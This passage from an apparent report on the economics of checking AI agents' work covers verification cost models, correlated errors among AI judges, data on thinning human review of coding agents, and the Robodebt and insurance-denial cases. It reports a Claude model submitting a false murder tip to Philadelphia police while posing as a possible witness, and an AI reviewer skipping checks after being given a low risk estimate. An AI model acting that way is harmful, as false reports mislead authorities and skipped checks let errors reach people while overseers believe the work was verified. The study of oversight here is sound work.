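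This would make well-paid expert work the most worrying case, since employers would have the most reason both to automate it and to leave it unchecked. But the result depends on the budget staying at 30. If an error mainly means that someone has to redo the work, higher wages make errors more expensive too, and the budget should rise with them. If the main harm is an injured patient or a collapsed roof, the loss depends little on what the checker earns. High wages should therefore most strongly encourage both automation and skipped checks where errors do damage that extra labor can't repair.

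Hiring a more experienced checker may not reduce the cost either. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues let pay rise faster than experience. If an expert with twice the experience checks in half the time but earns 2.3 times as much, each check costs 15 percent more.

### When a check pays for the firm and for society

The basic model takes the verification budget as given. A simple illustration shows how a firm might set it. Assume that a check finds every error and that fixing one costs nothing. Without a check, the firm expects to lose the error rate times its own loss from an error. It therefore checks when

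cost of a check < error rate × firm's own loss

An error may also harm customers or strangers, and this external cost does not appear in the firm's accounts. Society as a whole gains from the check when

cost of a check < error rate × (firm's own loss + external cost)

Suppose a check costs $6, the agent makes an error 2 percent of the time, and each error costs the firm $100 and other people $900. The check is worth $2 to the firm and $20 to society. The firm saves an average of $4 by skipping it, but other people lose a combined average of $18.

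With these losses, the firm checks only if the agent's error rate is above 6 percent, while society gains from checking at any rate above 0.6 percent. A better agent can therefore leave outsiders worse off. If an agent errs 8 percent of the time, the firm checks everything and no errors reach outsiders. If the rate falls to 2 percent, the firm stops checking, and outsiders receive errors in 2 percent of the work.

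Real checks can be more or less thorough, and Lijo models how much time a reviewer should spend. The longer the reviewer looks, the greater the chance of finding an error, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls to

threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. The threshold is an error rate of 0.85 percent. If the agent's error rate is higher than that, a reviewer who spends the ideal amount of time checking lets errors through at the threshold rate. Improving the agent while its error rate stays above the threshold therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of errors in the finished work.

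If the firm bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes, its threshold rises to 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10 percent. An agent that errs 8 percent of the time would then go unchecked, and the finished work would contain over nine times as many errors as it would if the firm bore all 600 minutes. The firm would also need much less evidence before it stopped checking. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.85 percent, someone has to audit 352 pieces of work and find no errors. Only 29 are needed for a threshold of 10 percent.

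A routine software update could take an employer from careful review of AI work to none. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in a worker's or an AI system's ability can switch the worker's best choice from checking delegated work to not checking it at all.

Catalini and colleagues add another reason why firms check too little. A firm pays the whole cost of its checking, but other firms can use the tools, precedents and knowledge about failures that the checking produces. In their extension, firms spend more on verification when they bear more of the harm, which is the argument for liability rules. They also spend more when they run more agents and less when they trust the agents more.

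### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues derive their results from assumptions and do not fit the model to data. They do not estimate how many tasks are in each zone or how fast tasks are moving between them. The model explains how unchecked work could accumulate, but it can't be used to estimate how much there is.

Their summary measure, the "measurability gap", can also mislead. It is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can do 40 percent of tasks and people can check a different 40 percent, the gap is zero, although nobody checks any of the agents' work. Catalini and colleagues recognize that the size of the Runaway Risk Zone is what matters, but they use the gap in their equations for how far agents drift from what people want.

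The model's treatment of feedback delay is also doubtful. An engineer can check the calculations for a bridge in a day, even if a mistake would take 20 years to cause a collapse. The formula would make this check thousands of times as expensive as one on work that would fail within a day. Catalini and colleagues defend this by counting the engineer's responsibility over the whole period as part of the cost. But a long delay probably matters more because the firm does not find out what its unchecked errors cost, and it may no longer exist by the time someone else does.

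The most important assumption is how Catalini and colleagues define verification. They count any check that software can perform, such as running a test on a program, as execution, so the cost to verify includes only the part that still needs human judgment. This makes it nearly true by definition that verification depends on scarce people. If automated tests replaced 95 percent of a reviewer's work, that would count as progress in automation, and verification would look as scarce as ever.

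When a computer checks mathematical proofs, the checking left for people can be small but still necessary. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library in which AI agents had translated 24 economics papers into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. By July 2026 the library contained 986,391 lines. Nobody has to read those lines to know that the proofs are valid, but someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original paper's meaning. Reading the statements is a shorter job, but the project had done little of this "expensive" human work.

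*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats automatic checking as a separate property of a task. In its framework, routine bug fixes take about the same total human effort as the amount of work grows, because agents can test their own results. Human effort on standard reports grows in proportion to the work, because a person has to review each one. Whether checking holds back the whole economy would then depend on how much work resembles reports rather than bug fixes.

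### How cheap AI checking has become

If AI lowers the cost of doing work, it might lower the cost of checking it too. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm uses either a human or an AI checker, whichever is cheaper, and the AI checker's price falls as computing power grows. By 2026, software companies were already using AI checkers on a large scale.

At Meta, the average human-submitted code change contained 106 percent more lines than a year earlier, and each developer submitted 51 percent more changes a month. Together, these imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR that can approve changes without a human reviewer.

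RADAR first rejects any change of a kind that always needs human review. A separate model then predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. If the risk is low enough, a language model reviews the code and must give at least 8 out of 10 as its confidence that the code is safe, and then automated tests run. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Developers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

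RADAR handles only changes that already look safe, so those rates do not show that it reviews better than people do. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, even if the same person reviewed every change. The results do show that a company can stop human review of much routine work without an obvious rise in failures.

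Meta also saves labor by checking the instructions behind a change as well as the change itself. Engineers write standard instructions for an agent, such as how to remove unused code. A set of instructions qualifies for automatic approval only if its changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and few reversals. Some of the human checking therefore covers thousands of changes at once and no longer grows in step with the agent's output. This works because failures in Meta's software usually show up quickly. An insurer that learned about wrongly refused claims a year later could not rely on a 60-day record.

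AI reviewers do much worse on errors that have already escaped other checks. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later recheck. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Each model ran at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons and tests before answering.

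| Reviewer and effort | Cost per review | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, low | 0.2 cents | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku, high | 0.8 cents | 51% | 11% |
| Sonnet, high | 4.7 cents | 49% | 9% |
| Opus, medium | 9.5 cents | 47% | 6% |
| Opus, high | 12 cents | 45% | 6% |

Even the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong changes. The true figure may be lower, because the stricter tests sometimes check for behavior that the original request didn't require. This may be the case for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, and if so, a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look weak.

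A reviewer this cheap can be worth using even if it misses half the errors. In the earlier illustration, the firm skipped a $6 human check because it was worth only $2 to the firm. The firm would buy an AI check that costs 12 cents and catches 55 percent of errors, because that check is worth $1.10 to it. The expected loss to society would then fall from $20 to $9. A $6 human check that caught the remaining errors would still be worth $9 to society but only 90 cents to the firm, which would have even less reason to pay for it. These figures assume that the AI does as well on other work as on Django code, and they leave out the cost of rejecting correct work.

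AI checking costs more when it covers every step. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that having an AI check each step of a coding agent's work raised the total to between 2.1 and 3.9 times the cost without checks. For the $1 agent at the start of this section, that is at most $3.90, still much less than the $16 for a person.

The savings from AI review seem to come mainly from replacing human reviewers, not from helping them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but not additional serious ones, and did not save them time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that when one mid-sized company told its staff to double their output with AI, the review load also doubled and AI review largely replaced human review.

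### Checkers that share the worker's blind spots

The main objection to AI checkers is that they may make the same mistakes as the agents they check. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini told Murray that this creates a false sense of confidence. In Catalini and colleagues' model, an AI checker makes more work look verified, while a penalty for shared errors speeds up the agents' drift from what people want. They assume the penalty is large rather than estimating it.

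Research on AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, supports the direction of this argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. Judges therefore overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, more accurate checkers will catch fewer additional errors than their accuracy suggests.

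Asking several models for a verdict helps less than it might seem to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges went together and found an average correlation of 0.391. The standard formula for how many independent judges such a panel is worth is

effective judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

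Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company, so the company may matter less than the 2025 results suggested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper model built to make decisions and found that it erred in the same places as language models. Some of this agreement may come from unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human raters. For example, if the human label is wrong and every judge is right, researchers will record a shared error.

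Giving an AI judge better information may improve its checks more than switching to a different model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a judge's failures depend more on how it is connected to the task than on which model it is. A judge that could not see the first model's instructions did a lot of damage, and a judge from another model family had the same problem. A firm that wants independent checks should therefore give the judge the original documents, the full instructions and a way to run tests, as well as the finished work.

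Lijo's experiment shows that this can work well but can also fail. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs and could look up each of nine figures in the companies' official filings. When it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure in all 20 cases. The agent and the reviewer were both Claude models, but that did not matter once the reviewer compared the brief with the filing.

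But the reviewer did not always check. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. When Lijo told it correctly that 30 percent of the briefs contained an error, no errors got through. When Lijo told it 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning it that the 3 percent was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment tested one model on planted errors, but it suggests that an AI checker, like a firm, can skip work because someone has given it a low estimate of the risk.

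### Where future checkers will come from

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. If agents take over the tasks that junior employees used to learn from, there may be fewer experts to check the agents later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and describe it with a simple equation:

yearly change in experience = time spent doing the work + time spent in simulated practice − share lost each year × experience

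In the long run, experience levels off at the time spent on work and practice each year divided by the share of experience lost each year. If automation halves that time, experience eventually halves, and the cost of verification doubles if wages stay the same. If people lose 10 percent of their experience a year through retirement and forgetting, half of this decline takes about seven years. An employer that stopped hiring juniors would save their pay immediately but might not notice a shortage of reviewers until much later.

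Some evidence suggests that the first step has already begun. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, while employment was stable or growing where people mostly use it as an aid. Catalini and colleagues also cite Matt Beane's 2019 research, which found that trainees in robotic surgery got less practice in the operating room and had to find unofficial ways to learn.

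Adams and colleagues note that code review teaches Meta's engineers about code they did not write, and that automatic approval reduces this learning. They consider the trade-off favorable so far because RADAR handles changes unlike those people typically review, but expect that this could change as RADAR takes on more.

The employment figures show fewer young people in certain jobs, but they do not measure whether capable checkers are scarce. Employers may also have hired fewer young people for reasons unrelated to AI. And AI can help beginners. In a study of customer support that Lijo reviews, less-skilled workers with an AI assistant resolved 30 percent more cases an hour, and the quality of their work rose. The assistant may have supplied the good answers, so this does not prove that the workers learned to recognize bad ones, but it makes it less certain that beginners who work with AI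 will learn less.

The equation also omits what people learn by checking. A junior claims adjuster who compares an agent's decisions with the policy, and later finds out which were wrong, should gain some of the experience that in the model comes only from doing the work or practicing it. How much probably depends on whether the insurer requires the adjuster to make a real decision or just click "approve."

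Catalini and colleagues use "experience" to mean both what one expert knows and what the whole economy knows. This creates another problem in the extension where pay rises faster than experience, because less experienced checkers are then cheaper per check. Taken literally, the extension implies that a loss of experience would lower the cost to verify, whereas the missing junior loop depends on that cost rising. The argument holds only if experts become scarce enough that their pay rises, and the model does not show how that would happen.

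The need for human checkers could shrink along with their number. When an expert corrects an agent, the correction can become training data for later agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse" because experts help to automate their own jobs. If this training works quickly enough, agents could learn to do many checks before today's experts retire. It would work least well for tasks where feedback is slow, because people can't label errors they haven't discovered yet. Firms would also most need people with long experience for those tasks.

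Simulated practice could replace some of the lost training, much as pilots train in flight simulators. But a firm that pays for it may lose the trainee to a competitor that paid nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to hire checkers who are already trained, even if all firms would be better off with more experienced checkers. To test whether the loss of training is becoming a problem, an insurer could plant known errors in agents' work. It could then compare how many errors are found by adjusters who learned the job before agents arrived and by newer adjusters with the same number of years of experience.

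## How closely people review AI agents in use

High checking costs give employers a reason to review less of what agents do, but only records of real use can show whether they actually review less. The quantity of review is the share of an agent's work that a person looks at, and its quality is the share of errors that person catches. Quantity is much easier to measure because software logs every approval and comment, although an approval looks the same in the log however much of the work the reviewer read.

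### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action before taking it, but they could turn on full automatic approval instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users did this more often as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

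These figures could mean that people are reviewing agents less closely. A user who approves everything in advance no longer sees each action before it happens, and even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interrupting. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" than beginners. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

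Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users are becoming more selective in their review, watching for moments when they are needed instead of approving every step. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These changes are consistent with selective review, but also with staff paying less attention as the agent improved.

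Interruptions are also a rough measure of checking. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32 percent were to correct Claude or give it missing technical context. Another 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to carry on alone. If these proportions are the same for all users, corrections and added context rose with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 percent of turns. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance.

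Researchers would need to know which turns contained a mistake to tell whether experienced users are reviewing more selectively or just reviewing less. If they are reviewing more selectively, they should interrupt mainly when the agent is going wrong, and their finished work should contain no more of the agent's mistakes than beginners' work of similar difficulty. If they are just reviewing less, it should contain more. The researchers would also have to follow the same people over time, because users who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session.

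### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct measure of review quality, an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

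Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an AI check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. It blocked 89 percent of them. The published totals imply these results:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Running both checks together would have caught 89.6 percent, so the person would have added almost nothing. Testers rejected 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5 percent of those it allowed. Six cases are too few to be sure, but people and AI checkers may miss some of the same dangers, as different AI judges do.

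People might do better on their own projects, where a deleted file would matter to them. But a quarter of real interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, so the user has nothing to reject. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of constant confirmations, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

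In real use, people approve 97 percent of permission requests. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent if one command in 100 were dangerous, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This difference is also hard to interpret, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

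Users are much more critical when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Some will have changed their minds rather than found an error, but people do seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. This is the best evidence that people review selectively, while the decline from 17 to 5 percent supports the view that their review of individual commands is thinning. An employer with limited review hours might therefore catch more errors by having people examine plans and leaving routine commands to software. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

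### Code review as output grows

Code review usually comes later, when a developer or an agent submits a finished change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of changes per engineer within a year. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each handled about twice as many changes.

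The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The total amount of human review still grew. There were 3.1 times as many changes, so the number with human comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. But the amount of code grew faster than human review, much as in Gan's arithmetic.

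Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also can't show how many errors reviewers caught. If 10 percent of changes contain an error and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 2 percent of changes go out with an error. If better agents then reduce the error rate to 4 percent and reviewers catch only half, the result is still 2 percent. The share of changes reversed would stay the same even though reviewers had become much worse at catching errors.

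Open-source projects, whose code and reviews are public, allow a comparison between agents and people. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written changes on GitHub got no review. This sounds alarming, but review habits differ between projects. In projects that had changes from both agents and people, the agents' changes were more likely to get a review:

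| Who reviewed the change | Agent-written (9,616 changes) | Human-written (5,574 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

People took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones, but their comments differed more. About 26 percent of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2 percent on human-written changes. The remaining comments also include remarks like "thanks." A count of human comments therefore overstates how much people are evaluating agents' work.

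Individual reviewers also seem to approve more and comment less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-written changes, with 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

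Approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which counts against better agents as the explanation. The changes also did not get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. This argument is weak, since a careful reviewer also has less to say about good code. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, so nobody can tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

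The typical wait for a review in their data also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of a backlog rather than slower reading. AI reviewers may not solve this problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found no support in its survey for the idea that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. Its interviews suggest that people turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded.

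*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research software, the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Human review generally declined as signs of AI use increased. When contributors submitted unusually large volumes, human reviewers commented on specific lines in only 3 to 7 percent of their changes.

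All these studies concern software, which people can test before releasing it. In medicine, law or finance, judging an agent's work may take nearly as much expertise as doing it. Reviewers in those fields may keep checking for longer, but tests would catch fewer of the errors they miss.

### Supervision of well-paid work

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index found that conversations about the best-paid work have 1.53 times as many turns as those about the worst-paid. Anthropic infers that people stay involved in the most valuable work. The extra turns give users more chances to notice a mistake, which counts against the idea that people supervise agents least on well-paid work because high wages discourage checking.

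However, Claude also wrote more per turn in that work, so the user stepped in about a quarter less often for a given amount of text. Turns are an imperfect measure of checking, because a user might ask for something new without reading the last answer.

The choice of product can matter much more than the wage. A typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while a typical Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points, about two-thirds of which arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products used Sonnet, a mid-priced class of Claude models, so the difference isn't just due to the model used.

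The wage comparison covers only chat and Cowork, so it may not hold if well-paid work moves to products like Claude Code. Some people who write blog posts in a programming tool are probably unusual users with their own automated routines. Someone who gives only one prompt may still read the finished post very carefully. Comparing an insurer's high-wage and low-wage offices would better test whether wages affect supervision.

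### What managers say they want

Managers say they value oversight highly. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms and asked each to imagine needing more staff long term. The survey described the work to a random half as standardized tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, and to the rest as tasks requiring professional judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, and how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results critically.

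Compared with standardized tasks, complex tasks lowered managers' willingness to use AI by 0.54 points, from 3.21, and raised the importance of review by 0.15 points, from 4.32. The scale exaggerates the difference between these changes because review already scored close to the maximum. Willingness fell by about a quarter of the possible decrease, while the importance of review rose by about a fifth of the possible increase. Managers might still deal with difficult work mainly by keeping it away from AI rather than by planning more review, but the similar proportions weaken that interpretation.

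Managers could also call review "very important" without saying how many hours of checking they would pay for or what they would give up to afford it. Researchers would learn more by telling managers what each review costs and asking how many of 100 results they would have a person check. They could also vary the pay for the job that AI would replace. All the tasks in Rost and Stephany's study were for entry-level employees, so the results can't show whether managers want more oversight of expensive work.

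### A false tip to the police

Some mistakes by AI agents go unnoticed because nothing appears to fail. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages during a test, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to the department.

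The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The 81 days cover both finding the tip and telling the police, so Anthropic may have found it sooner. Anthropic reports in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

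The case shows how long feedback can take. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, but the police website accepted the false tip like any other. Claude had also presented itself as somebody who might know about the case, so police reading the form would have had no obvious reason to contact Anthropic. If the tip had not ended up in spam, detectives might have spent time investigating it because of Anthropic's mistake. The case occurred in a test, so it is not evidence of how often agents make such mistakes at work or how closely employers watch them.

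## Tasks where the saving is large and checking is weak

The false tip to the Philadelphia police did little damage, but similar mistakes could do much more in work that employers have a strong reason to automate and little reason to check. Readers can identify such work by estimating six things about a task: its wage bill, its labor cost share, whether a tool can do it, how much checking costs compared with doing the work, the feedback delay, and who bears the consequences of an error.

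### A procedure for ranking tasks

Defining the task narrowly helps, because people can estimate the cost of checking a blood pressure prescription renewal but not of checking "medicine" as a whole.

The first three estimates narrow the list of tasks. A task stays on the list if a tool for the work already exists and the task's wage bill would cover the fixed cost of an agent. An employer would use its own wage bill, while a regulator would use the whole industry's. The labor cost share indicates how far the price of the work could fall, but it doesn't determine whether a task stays on the list.

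Each task that passes gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the other three estimates.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of a check, relative to doing the work** | Under 10% | 10% to 50% | Over 50% |
| **Feedback delay** | Hours or days | Weeks or months | A year or more |
| **Who bears an error** | Mostly the employer | The employer and others, or others who can easily get it corrected | Mostly people who cannot easily contest it |

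The total runs from 0 to 6, and a higher score means weaker checking. If two tasks tie, the one whose errors are harder to undo ranks higher.

The resulting order is a judgment, because the cutoffs are arbitrary and adding the points treats the three estimates as equally important. The severity of errors only breaks ties. The score is mainly useful for helping people who disagree about a task identify which estimate they disagree on.

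The last row matters because firms tend to skip checks that protect only outsiders. In some work, the employer even profits from an error. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the claimant contests the refusal, so when a check finds the mistake, the insurer pays for both the reviewer and the claim.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, replaced staff investigation of suspected welfare debts with automated notices. People on benefits had to report their income every two weeks, and the government compared their reports with tax records. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the system divided a person's yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported.

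This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose somebody earns $2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Their yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 per two-week period, so the system would calculate $1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 periods without work. An employee could have found the mistake by looking at the dates on the person's pay slips, but the system could raise the debt without that check.

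The government launched the scheme in 2015. By late 2016 it had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to an account of the Royal Commission's 2023 report published in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. If each notice took an hour to check, checking them all would have required more than 500 full-time staff.

About 526,000 people received notices. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 of them, or nearly $2,000 each. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives a figure of $1.7 billion in debts against 443,000 people. The numbers of people probably differ because some notices did not lead to a debt and some people with debts never paid. To repay the money, people took out loans or drew on their retirement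 savings. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal," as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Checking would have been cheap compared with the harm. If an employee costs $50 an hour, spending one hour on each of 526,000 cases would cost about $26 million, and ten hours on each would cost $263 million. The government later agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement. But it had started the scheme to save billions, and every false debt that a reviewer canceled would have reduced the apparent saving.

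The lack of human review was only one of the failures. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Because every notice relied on the same rule, acting on one legal review of that rule could have prevented most of the harm at a tiny fraction of the cost of checking each case. Quick feedback therefore helps only if it reaches someone able and willing to stop the system.

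The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The government that accepted the inquiry's recommendations says it has since created thousands of permanent public service jobs, restoring some of the labor earlier governments had tried to do without.

### Refused health insurance claims

The families of two deceased patients sued the US insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care that the patients' insurance should have covered. The patients had private Medicare plans, which mostly serve people over 65, and needed care after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, according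 to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

Much of the dispute is about how much freedom the human reviewers had. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours. If the report is right, an employee could read every file carefully and still have almost no room to disagree with the algorithm. The company's records would show a person involved in each case, but that person could correct very few errors.

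A separate class action alleges that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, so skipping a real review could save a great deal of expensive labor. Cigna disputes the allegations.

By August 2026, nearly three years after the families sued UnitedHealth, the court had not decided whether anyone was wrongly denied care. On March 9, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request for company documents in six of seven categories (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). In May, the court moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether the case can be a class action to September 14 (*Order Amending Pretrial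 Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

The allegations don't prove that the tool made bad decisions. But whichever side is right, a court can take years to rule on whether an insurer's decisions were lawful, and a patient who needs rehabilitation now can't wait that long.

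### The Bun port

Checking held up much better when agents rewrote Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, the agents cost about 18 percent as much as the labor. However, Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, so the agents did not save money on payroll.

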